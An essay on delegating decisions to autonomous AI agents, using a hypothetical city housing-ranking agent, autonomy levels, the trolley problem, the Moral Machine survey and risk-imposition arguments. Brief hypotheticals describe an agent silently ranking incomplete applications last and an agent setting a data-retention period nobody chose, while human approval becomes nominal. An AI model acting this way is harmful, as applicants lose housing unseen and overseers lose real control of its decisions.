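# Delegating Decisions to Autonomous AI Systems: Agency, Accountability and the Limits of the Trolley Problem

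## What it means to delegate a decision to a machine

To delegate is to give another party the authority to make a decision or carry out a task on one's behalf. Parliaments delegate to agencies, and patients to surgeons. People and institutions now also delegate to AI systems, and many of these decisions affect other people: which job applicant gets an interview, which benefit claim an office pays first, when a car brakes, which computer a security program cuts off from a network. The ethics of such delegation covers the quality of the machine's choices, the act of delegating, and what happens when somebody objects to the result.

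In a hypothetical case, a city has far more applications for emergency housing than rooms, so it buys an AI agent, which is a language model like those behind chatbots, with tools that let it carry out tasks with many steps. Overnight, the agent reads the new applications and accompanying letters, looks the applicants up in city records and ranks them by need. One company built the model, a vendor built the product around it, and the city wrote a page of instructions setting the priorities. Cases involving small children, serious illness or flight from violence come first, but the instructions give these factors no weights. In the morning, a caseworker reviews each result before anyone gets a room. She has two hours for ninety files, or eighty seconds each, so she often just clicks to approve the result.

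### Tools, rules and advice

People often use computers without delegating any decisions to them. A caseworker who sorts applications by date in a spreadsheet has chosen the order herself and is using the spreadsheet as a tool.

A fixed rule comes closer to delegation. The city could award ten points for a child under five and five points for each week without a home, and have a program add them up. The total then determines who gets a room, but the council made that decision when it wrote the points table, and anyone with the form can work out the same total by hand. The city's page of instructions to the agent leaves open whether a diabetic man living in his car comes before a mother on a friend's sofa, and the agent's ranking settles it. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, called such systems "nondeterministic" in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's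 *SSA AI Chief*, and warned that they can do things their owners may not expect. He wants staff to keep testing them after launch, which would be unnecessary for a points table.

The line between applying a rule and delegating a decision is not always clear. A points table with fifty entries, some of them vague, leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever fills in the form. A statistical score computed from past cases is a fixed formula, but one that no council debated. A workable test is whether the people with authority have already settled the case or have left something for the system to settle.

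When an agent only advises, the person it advises keeps the authority to decide. If the caseworker looks at the agent's ranking, reads the files and makes up her own mind, the decision is hers.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), goes further than the plain definition. It defines "intelligent delegation" as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes roles, boundaries and intent clear, and gives the parties some ground for trusting each other. Passing work to a subroutine, a small program that a larger one calls on, is far more limited. The paper's definition is best read as an account of delegation done well. When the city switches on its agent, authority moves at once, because rooms start to be assigned by the agent's ranking. Whether responsibility also moves,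 or could ever move to a machine, is disputed, and a definition can't settle that dispute.

Their list of features that bear on how much to delegate is more useful for the housing case. One feature is reversibility. They class drafting an email as reversible and sending it as irreversible. The city can rerun a ranking in seconds, but it can't undo a night someone has spent in the cold. Another is verifiability, the difficulty and cost of checking a result. A mathematical proof is relatively easy to check, but the city will seldom learn how a family it turned away would have fared with a room, so a bad ranking can go unnoticed for years.

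### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Further training makes it good at answering questions and following instructions. On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when engineers connect it to tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email account. Software gives the model a task and a list of the tools. The model responds with the name of a tool and an input for it ("look up this applicant's record"). The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model produces the next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

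The term "AI agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is close to a definition of delegation. Anthropic describes them as systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Calling such a system an agent does not settle whether it is one in the philosophical sense. Software engineers use the word as a technical term for programs that act on their own (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *(No) Separation of Concerns*), while philosophers tie agency to intentions and mental states.

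### Degrees of autonomy

An autonomous system selects its actions without a human approving each one. Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation are a later example.

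*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | The user's part | What it could look like in the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The caseworker does the ranking and asks the agent to summarise a letter |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the files between them, and she can take over any of the agent's |
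| 3 | Consultant | The agent ranks everyone and asks for her view on unclear cases |
| 4 | Approver | The agent ranks and assigns rooms, and stops for her consent only in specified risky cases |
| 5 | Observer | The agent ranks and assigns rooms while she watches |

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and can do so independently of its capabilities. A very capable agent can still ask for consent before every step, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised. If that is right, a city can't explain an unsupervised system by pointing to progress in AI, because somebody decided to stop supervising it.

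Users, as well as developers, decide how much to delegate. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own products, examines how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Newer users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in oversight from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but a count of interruptions can't show how many errors users missed.

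The same system can also have different levels of autonomy for different work. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) assigns levels according to the task, its context and the rules of the collaboration. The city might let its agent fetch a record unasked, require consent before it emails an applicant, and bar it from deleting anything.

None of this shows whether the agent's output decides anything. In *Agentic AI and the Algorithm of Good*, Gounaris and Kosteletos (2026) distinguish technical autonomy, how far a system runs without human intervention, from decisional autonomy, how far it has the final say. They write, in a passage Cheong and colleagues quote, that a system can be technically autonomous "while remaining merely advisory in decisional terms". The housing agent works through the night with nobody in the building, but on paper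 it decides nothing, because nobody gets a room until the caseworker clicks to approve it.

Human control over a decision may exist only on paper. Gounaris and Kosteletos warn that advisory systems can become "tacitly regulatory", especially where people assume that AI is objective and effective. Cheong and colleagues similarly argue that programmers can approve code an agent wrote without controlling it. They draw this argument from the philosophical literature and say that nobody has tested their recommendations with software teams. Lack of staff can have the same effect as too much trust. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported in October that Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts. Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and monitor the network instead.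 At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for humans in the loop and compared the alternative to handing a child a gun, where the adult still has to answer for the consequences.

Calling an AI system "advisory" can affect which rules apply to it. In August 2026 the US government's personnel office advised that AI uses that support the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside the category that requires stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Less strict rules may be justified for tools that really do just support human decisions. But when the rules depend on the label, an office has an incentive to keep calling a system advisory after its staff have stopped reading the files.

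### How much agents do in 2026

Most of what agents do is still unlike the housing case. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from agents that outside customers had built on its models. Software engineering accounted for almost half. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still nearly 8,000 calls. The figures come from one provider, which used its own model to classify the calls, and they may miss human review that the provider can't see. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records were among the higher-risk groups.

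Companies verify much of this work but not all of it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Dynatrace in which humans verified 69% of the decisions that agents made in large enterprises, leaving nearly a third without a human check. About half of the agent projects in the survey had not got past a pilot. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for the exact percentage.

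Public offices are starting to give agents work much closer to the housing example. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* described agents taking on permits, benefits claims and document validation. Progress is patchy, though. MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* reported that Amy Gleason, a senior US official for digital services, said in November that employees at the federal health department still had no agents to work with.

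### The people around the decision

The designer is whoever builds or trains the system, which in the housing case means both the model company and the vendor. The city is the deployer, which puts the system to use for a purpose and sets its instructions, permissions and thresholds. The caseworker is the user, who works with the output. The applicants are the affected persons, whom the decision benefits or harms even if they never use the system or know it exists.

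The person who uses an agent can also be the person with something at stake. Gleason told her audience that she had used an agent to chase a tax refund from the District of Columbia. It found that the refund was waiting on a utility bill, requested the bill, uploaded it and phoned the city. If the agent had bungled the job, she would have borne most of the loss herself. The caseworker, by contrast, has a home however the ranking turns out. Gleason also raised a problem of authority that applies to both cases. An agent with a person's login may have all of that person's access, even if the person wants it to do only a few things.

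Much of what looks like the machine's initiative comes from people in these roles. *Behind the Paper*, an author's note to an article on shared human and AI agency, holds that human decisions, institutional goals and technical design both enable and limit that initiative. This is true as far as it goes, but some choices are not made by anyone in these roles. Cheong and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a feature to a program and also sets how long the feature keeps people's data. A developer approves the change, but perhaps nobody chose the period. The housing agent might likewise push every application with a missing page to the bottom of the list, though the model company, the vendor and the city never considered the matter and the caseworker sees only a low rank.

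### Three questions

Delegating a decision to a machine raises three questions. The first is what the machine should do, which for the city means whom the agent should rank first and whose idea of need it should use. The second is whether the machine should be the one to decide, even if its rankings are good. The third is who is accountable when a family spends the winter in a car because of a missing page.

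Public debate has focused mostly on the first of these, often through the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway tram. Braun (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna, argues that this is the wrong emphasis and that delegation is "more relevant than the actual ethical problems of AI systems". Because ethical theories disagree, he argues, no design can make a machine ethical by everyone's standards. Meanwhile, people treat handing decisions over as progress and hardly examine it, although it is a political choice that changes how they live together. He also draws on the study of principals and agents in politics and business, where the worry is less how much an agent knows than whether it will suitably represent the interests of the party it acts for. He concludes that societies should ask when, why and how to delegate,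 and should keep open the option not to delegate even where a cost-benefit calculation favours the machine.

The point about neglect is strong, because a city can spend months comparing vendors without asking whether it should buy a ranking at all. The claim that delegation matters more is harder to defend. Braun grants that the two questions are connected, and the connection is close, because the housing department can't sensibly decide whether to hand over the ranking until it knows how often the agent misreads a letter.

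Keeping decisions in human hands also harms people, for example through delays. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that an automated system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (not an AI agent, as far as the reporting shows) helped cut the average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81. The department put accuracy at 94% when it counted single issues but 83% when it counted whole claims, and a veterans' organisation told Congress that quality should matter more than speed. Without the error rate of the slower process, we can't tell from these figures whether the change left veterans better off.

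## What the trolley problem asks and what it leaves out

The British philosopher Philippa Foot described the runaway tram case in a 1967 article about abortion. Five men are working on one track and one man on another, and the driver can only steer between the two. The tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man. Foot compared this with a case in which a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent person and has him executed. Here too one death would save five, yet few people think the judge may do it.

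Foot used the pair to test the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect but may not aim at it. The doctrine fits both verdicts. The driver would be glad if the one man escaped, whereas the judge's plan works only if the innocent person dies. Foot thought a simpler distinction could explain the verdicts, between negative duties not to harm others and positive duties to help them. The negative duties are usually stricter. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as he can. The judge would have to kill one person to help five.

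Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the problem in 1976, and in 1985 she replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he fails to save the five but doesn't kill them. On Foot's account he should leave the switch alone, because turning it means killing one person to help five. Most people think he may turn it. Thomson's footbridge case offers the same choice between killing one and letting five die, but the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people think that is wrong. The difference between killing and letting die therefore can't explain why people judge the two cases differently. Philosophers have proposed other explanations, such as whether someone redirects an existing threat or uses a person's body to stop it.

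Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the question of why some people, using some methods, may kill a smaller number to save a larger one, while others, using other methods, may not. Nyholm (2023) takes this formulation from Frances Kamm in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. The same question applies to a surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient to save five others. Philosophers have not settled it, and Thomson herself changed her mind in 2008, deciding that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

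### From trams to cars

The tram case is easy to adapt to a self-driving car. Software replaces the driver, five pedestrians stand in the road, and one person stands where the car would go if it swerved. Kamm imagined a similar case in a 1996 book, in which the makers of a self-driving ambulance must choose in advance whether it will always rush dying patients to hospital, even if it hits pedestrians on the way. In 2015, when companies were already testing self-driving cars, the philosopher Patrick Lin wrote that the trolley problem "may now occur in the real world". Newspapers took up the idea at about the same time.

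Lin also argued that the question matters more for software than for a human driver, because programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to get it right and so bear more responsibility if the outcome is bad (quoted in Roff, 2018, *The folly of trolleys*).

Carmakers soon found that any answer could lose them customers. Surveys by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues found that people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own car to protect its occupants. At the Paris motor show in 2016, a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's cars would always put their occupants first. After an outcry, he withdrew the statement, saying it had been taken out of context. Nyholm suggests that he may have expected the statement to please buyers and not thought about everyone else on the road.

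### The Moral Machine

The same research group ran a far larger survey, reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Its website showed visitors two pictures of a self-driving car facing an unavoidable accident. In one the car stayed on course, and in the other it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared the other, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The twenty characters included a baby in a stroller, doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

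Visitors answered thirteen dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve covered six features, with two dilemmas each for species, number, sex, age, fitness and social status. The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Together, these choices allowed about 26 million scenarios. The site opened in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues report over 2.3 million participants in their manuscript.

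Because the scenes varied at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately. They took the probability that respondents spared characters with a feature, subtracted the probability that they spared characters with its opposite, and averaged over everything else in the scene. For age, the difference was 0.49. Since one group lives and the other dies, this means respondents saved the young over the old in about three cases out of four.

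Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. They spared criminals less often than dogs. Almost half a million people filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and none of the preferences reversed when respondents were grouped by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion.

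Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the Southern one, which is largely Latin American. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries gave more weight to social status.

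Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers should take these preferences seriously. People hope self-driving cars will save lives, but the cars can do so only if the public buys them and tolerates them on the road, which the researchers think depends partly on the rules the cars follow in a crash. Even if ethicists agreed on the rules, their work would be useless if the public rejected those rules and kept driving. Policymakers therefore need to know what people think, though they don't have to follow it. Awad and colleagues cite Germany, where in 2017 an official ethics commission ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age. They say a government that takes that line must explain it to a public that strongly prefers to save children, and must be ready for the backlash when a car kills one.

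The philosopher John Harris objected that societies should base decisions about life and death on careful legal and moral deliberation rather than on gut reactions to cartoons. This is a good reason not to turn the average answers into rules, but the researchers had already said they were not proposing that. Their argument depends only on the answers predicting what people will buy and tolerate. It isn't clear that they do, since the visitors were self-selected and the Mercedes episode shows how badly a company can misjudge what the public will accept.

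The averages are also hard to interpret. A visitor had to save either the executive or the homeless man and could not reply that status shouldn't count. Visitors who believed that would presumably choose arbitrarily, and over many dilemmas their choices would cancel out. A small average preference for executives could therefore come from a minority who always save the executive, even if most people think a car should ignore status.

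### Where the comparison breaks down

Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that programming a car for accidents is a different kind of problem from the trolley cases. One difference is that the bystander knows five people will die if he does nothing and one if he turns the switch, while a car's designers have only probabilities. Exposing five people to a 1% risk of death and exposing one person to a 5% risk both give an expected 0.05 deaths. Some people would think it fairer to spread the risk and others would see no difference, and judgments about cases where the deaths are certain don't tell us who is right. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that in their scenarios it was always certain who was a child and who would die, an assumption they call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

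A rule about whom to save would not have helped in some real crashes, because the software failed to identify what was in front of the car. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white truck that its sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky, and the man in the car died.

Nyholm and Smids also pointed out that the bystander acts alone and immediately. Engineers, managers, regulators and insurers can spend years deciding how a car should behave, and they can consult the people it will put at risk. Their choice also covers every car that runs the software, so it is more like setting a policy than pulling a switch.

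The trolley cases also leave out responsibility. Nyholm describes a philosophy class on the footbridge case in which a student asks whether the person who pushes the man would go to prison, and the teacher tells the student to ignore that and say what would be right. After a real crash, nobody can set aside the question of responsibility. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016. Tesla denied all responsibility for the death in its car. Uber offered a settlement to the family of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian whom one of its test cars killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

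Responsibility can change the answer to the dilemma as well as what happens afterwards. In the standard cases, everyone on the tracks is equally innocent, but on a road one person may have caused the danger by driving recklessly. Kamm and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen both think that such a person may have to bear more of the risk. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving puts others at risk. He thinks this follows from how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed, even if one thinks the bystander should divert the trolley. If he is right, designers can't derive the rule for a car from the answer to the trolley problem.

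The Moral Machine included one kind of fault, since some of its pedestrians crossed illegally. But the car could still cause the accident, as in a scenario where its brakes fail. A pedestrian who crosses illegally does not cause that failure, and respondents could say only whether she should die for breaking the rule.

### Ordinary driving

Another complaint is that trolley cases start too late, after the decisions that created the emergency. The novelist Dorothy Allison, discussing a similar puzzle about who gets a place in a lifeboat, said the only proper question was why there weren't more lifeboats. For a car, the equivalent question is often why it was going so fast.

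The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich came to this view while working with car engineers in a laboratory at Stanford. He had expected to discuss whether a car should save its passengers or pedestrians, but the engineers spent their meetings on how it should approach a crosswalk. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, he explains that this was hard because any car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to stop for a child who runs out at the last second. Walking pace is too slow for people who need to get somewhere, so whoever sets the speed accepts some risk to children in return for shorter journeys. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h needs almost three times the distance it needs at 30.

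Copying human drivers would not avoid the choice. Himmelreich cites researchers in Portland who found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. A car that learned from those drivers could do the same. Each of these harms is small, but they happen at crossings every day, and no trolley case would reveal them.

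Himmelreich calls the extreme cases a distraction. His examples don't fully support this, because setting a speed limit at a crossing also means weighing one person's life against other people's convenience, and designers still need some view about how to do that. But he is right that the speed setting will affect far more people than any rule about swerving. Similarly, the housing agent's practice of ranking every application with a missing page last affects more people than a choice between two families for the last free room, and debating that choice would leave the practice unexamined.

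### How a car picks an action

Heather Roff, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, bases her objection on the mathematics of driving. She thinks a self-driving car will most likely use a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), which models a series of choices by a system that can't fully see its surroundings.

A POMDP has a set of states the world might be in (the pedestrian is waiting, or she is about to step out) and a set of actions (keep going, slow down). It also has probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the sensors will register in each state, and it gives every outcome a number, a reward or a cost. The software never knows the true state, so it keeps a probability for each possible one. Engineers call this set of probabilities a belief. After an action *a* and a new sensor reading *o*, the software updates the belief:

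new probability of state *s′* ∝ P(*o* | *s′*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × old probability of *s*

The sum runs over all the states *s* the world might have been in before. The software works out how likely each new state is, given the possible earlier states and the car's action, and then gives more weight to the states that fit the sensor reading. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones. The car takes the action the policy assigns, reads its sensors and repeats the process.

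A simplified, single-step example shows how ethical judgments enter through the penalties engineers set. A woman is standing at the kerb, and the software estimates a probability *p* that she will step out. The engineers have set a penalty of 1,000 for hitting her and 5 for slowing down. If she steps out, a car at full speed hits her half the time, and a car that has slowed hits her one time in fifty. Keeping speed has an expected penalty of 500*p*, while slowing has an expected penalty of 5 + 20*p*, so slowing has the lower expected penalty once *p* is above about 1%. If the engineers double the penalty for a collision, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and the car slows for many more people who were not going to cross.

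Roff argues that hardly anything in the trolley problem fits such a system. The bystander makes one choice with full knowledge of the results, but the car makes a long series of choices based on beliefs that may be wrong. She also describes cars that improve their policies through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and receiving rewards. To teach such a car to make the right choice in a dilemma, engineers would have to run it through versions of the dilemma hundreds or even thousands of times. (One team let a flying robot crash more than 11,500 times so that it could learn to navigate.) They would also have to specify beforehand which outcome was right, but philosophers don't agree on that, and surveys only show what people think. Roff concludes that the trolley problem is a red herring and that ethical scrutiny belongs on the engineers and the objectives they choose.

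Her point about uncertainty holds for almost any method a car might use, but her point about training applies only to systems that learn their policies from rewards. In the crossing example, nobody trained the car on that woman. The software worked out an action from probabilities and the penalties assigned to outcomes, and it could do the same in a dilemma that no engineer had foreseen. An engineer who gives every death the same penalty and adds the penalties up has taken a side on whether numbers count, even without having heard of Foot, because the car will then hit one person rather than five whenever the other risks are equal.

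Roff accepts that designers must find some way to settle conflicts between objectives, but she calls this a technological choice about values and denies that it brings the trolley problem back. The choice certainly doesn't involve a single dramatic moment, but designers still face the moral question of how much harm to one person is acceptable to save another when they fill in the cost table, and they can't answer it with mathematics.

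### What simplified cases can still do

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases. One, which he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument", is that such crashes will hardly ever occur. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall, for example, holds that when a normally working car can't stop in time, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Himmelreich doubts that a car going too fast to avoid a crash could make a meaningful choice.

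Keeling replies that the cases are idealisations and don't need to be likely. Physicists use the ideal gas law although it does not describe the behaviour of every real gas. Similarly, a trolley case leaves out all but one or two features so that people can see whether those features matter to them. If you change your mind when the only difference is that the one person is a passenger instead of a pedestrian, you have learned something about your values that you would have missed in a real crash, with its rain and blurred sensor readings. The philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White add that Foot's and Thomson's early papers help to distinguish people already involved in a crash from those whom a swerve would drag into it. A rule that only minimises deaths ignores this distinction.

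The comparison with physics also points to a weakness in the defence. Physicists know enough about how real gases depart from the ideal law to correct for it, but it is much less clear how to correct a moral verdict for risk. Suppose someone concludes from the footbridge case that nobody may kill one person to save five. That conclusion doesn't settle whether a carmaker must also forbid a manoeuvre with a 1% chance of killing a cyclist. If such manoeuvres are forbidden, the car can hardly drive anywhere. If they are allowed, the carmaker needs a principle for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the footbridge case can't provide one.

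Even so, someone has to choose the trade-offs. Awad and colleagues note that in the more common situations, where harm is possible but not certain, a car still divides risk among the people around it. Simplified cases can help the people choosing the trade-offs work out what they think. The housing council could compare two invented applications that differ only in whether the family has a child under five, and then two that differ only in weeks without a home. Its members would soon discover whether they agreed on the weights missing from their page of instructions. Nyholm recommends using trolley cases in roughly this way, as one method among several, and points out that even listing their faults has helped to show what matters on real roads.

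### Dilemmas as tests for machines

Using a dilemma to examine one's own values is different from using it to test a machine. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* uses the example of trolley-style problems for self-driving cars to argue that researchers misapply thought experiments when they use them to validate decision-making software. A validation test needs a correct answer, but philosophers devised these cases because they disagreed about the correct answer or the reason for it. Comparing a program's choices with the average responses on the Moral Machine website shows only how closely the program agrees with the people who responded.

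The same caution applies to language models, which are easy to test this way because anyone can type in a dilemma and read the reply. A single reply is weak evidence even of what the model will say next time, because the wording or the order of the options may have affected it. A careful tester would rephrase the case, swap the options and repeat the question many times.

Consistent answers would still reveal little about how an agent behaves at work. In a dilemma, the tester has already picked out the two parties and told the model what will happen to each. The housing agent gets ninety applications and a pile of letters, some containing mistakes, and nothing in them indicates that a moral choice is involved. A model might reply every time that age should make no difference and still rank older applicants lower, perhaps because they write shorter letters. To detect this, the city would have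 to test the agent on its actual task, for example by submitting the same file twice with only the date of birth changed. That test would miss the effect of letter length, so the city would also need to compare how real applicants of different ages fared.

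## Whose decision the machine makes

In the crossing example, the car slowed once the chance that the woman would step out passed about 1%, because engineers had set the penalties that way. A driver late for work or an official responsible for every crossing in the country might have weighed the same risk differently, but the car can use only one set of penalties.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. A moral proxy is a system that decides on behalf of some human or group, so people should judge its choices from that party's standpoint. Thoma is concerned with systems that can't bear moral responsibility themselves and so must be standing in for someone who can. That could be a low-level agent, meaning the kind of person who used to make the decision, such as a driver or the caseworker in the housing office. It could also be a high-level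 agent, such as a designer or regulator, who controls many of the system's decisions at once.

A driver faces one woman at one kerb, while a regulator has to consider how many people will die across millions of crossings. Much of the writing on self-driving cars adopts the driver's view without defending it. The Moral Machine, for example, showed visitors one crash at a time. Thoma argues that the right choice can differ between the two positions when outcomes are uncertain. Some philosophers assume it is the same, in which case adopting the driver's view would hardly matter.

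### One rescue and a hundred rescues

Suppose a computerised rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral decision-maker, who looks only at the average, will choose it. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the certain rescue even after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone who disagrees, she lowers the chance of saving the three to 34%. The average is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre must still choose the second accident, despite a 66% chance of saving nobody.

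Choosing the certain rescue is risk averse because it means accepting a lower average result to avoid a bad outcome. People are often risk averse with money too. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked people in Germany what they would pay for a coin toss that returned €100 or nothing. They offered €12.86 on average, although the toss has an expected value of €50.

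Preferring a certain sum of money to a gamble has a simple explanation, which is that the more you have, the less an extra euro matters to you. This explanation doesn't work for lives, because the third person's life matters as much as the first's. Someone who prefers the certain rescue must be averse to risk itself. The standard method of designing AI systems doesn't allow for this aversion, since it aims to maximise the expected score on whatever objectives the engineers have set. The car at the crossing was risk neutral about penalties for this reason. Thoma points out that designers build in risk neutrality largely without discussing it.

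Now suppose a designer has to choose one rule for a hundred such rescues. Always taking the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves three people for each success, or 150 on average, and it does worse only if 33 or fewer of the hundred attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is about 0.04% (Thoma says only that it is below 0.5%). Rejecting the gamble now looks unreasonable, because it is almost certain to save more people.

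In Thoma's driving case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance the person will fall into its path and die. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance a car from behind will crash into it, killing the two people in that car. Staying causes 0.003 deaths on average and changing lanes causes 0.002. Thoma thinks many people would stay, to rule out killing two people. The intuition is weaker here than in the rescue case, because neither choice is safe and staying is three times as likely to kill somebody.

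Across 100,000 such incidents, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Thoma puts the chance that staying kills fewer than 250 at below 0.1%, and the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 at about 0.7%. An exact calculation gives 0.14% and 0.68%, so her first figure is slightly too low, but this doesn't affect her argument. A more direct test is whether changing lanes kills more people overall than staying. The gap between the two totals averages 100 deaths, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 26. Changing lanes therefore does worse only if the gap falls almost four standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000.

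The closer the two options are, the more repetitions are needed before the gamble reliably does better. In the version with a 34% chance of success, the gamble would still do worse about 46% of the time across 100 rescues. That chance would fall below 1% only after around 27,000 rescues. A national regulator might oversee that many, but a local rescue service never would, so a high-level agent doesn't automatically oversee enough rescues to make the gamble reliably better.

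In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson discussed a similar pattern, in which someone refuses a single bet but accepts a long series of the same bet. Thoma says that when one person does this, it is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. But in her cases the rescue coordinator and the designer are different people with different choices to make, so neither is inconsistent. She also accepts that a low-level agent who faces the same kind of risk very often may have reason to be risk neutral. Someone whose AI agent makes small purchases for her all day could be in that position.

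### When copies fail together

All these figures assume, as Thoma stipulates, that the instances are independent, so the result of one rescue doesn't change the odds of the next. That is a fair assumption for a hundred human coordinators in different towns, but copies of one program can share a fault. If the software overestimates how long people survive in cold water, a chance it puts at 50% may really be 35% in every winter rescue. If the housing agent misreads letters by people writing in a second language, it will do so every night, whereas different caseworkers would make different mistakes.

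The effect is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the correlation between any two instances, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. Over *n* instances, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is

1 + (*n* − 1)*r*

times what it would be if they were independent. For a hundred rescues, a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 10.9. The standard deviation rises from 15 lives to about 50, which is as large as the gamble's average advantage.

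| Correlation between rescues | Standard deviation, in lives saved | Chance that gambling saves fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 21 | about 1% |
| 0.1 | 50 | about 17% |
| 1 | 150 | 50% |

The two middle rows use a beta-binomial model, in which every rescue has the same unknown success rate. A correlation of 0.1 then means the rate is typically within about 16 percentage points of 50%. In the last row, the designer must choose between saving 100 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 300, which is the original dilemma with a hundred times as many lives. If caution was reasonable in the original, it is hard to see why it would be unreasonable at this scale.

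Large fleets are much more sensitive to correlation. In the driving case, a correlation of 0.0001 under each policy raises the chance that changing lanes kills more people than staying from 0.009% to about 13%. That correlation would arise if the risk of the rear collision were 0.1%, give or take a third, and the same for every car. Engineers would find it hard to estimate such a small risk that precisely. If the risk is above 0.15%, changing lanes kills more people on average than staying. At 0.2%, it kills an average of 400 people instead of the 200 expected at 0.1%, and repeating the manoeuvre makes the worse result more certain.

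Designers can update their software, so they don't have to settle all 100,000 cases at once. But rare harms take a long time to show up in the data. After 10,000 lane changes, designers would expect ten fatal collisions if the risk were 0.1% and fifteen if it were 0.15%, and chance could easily account for the difference.

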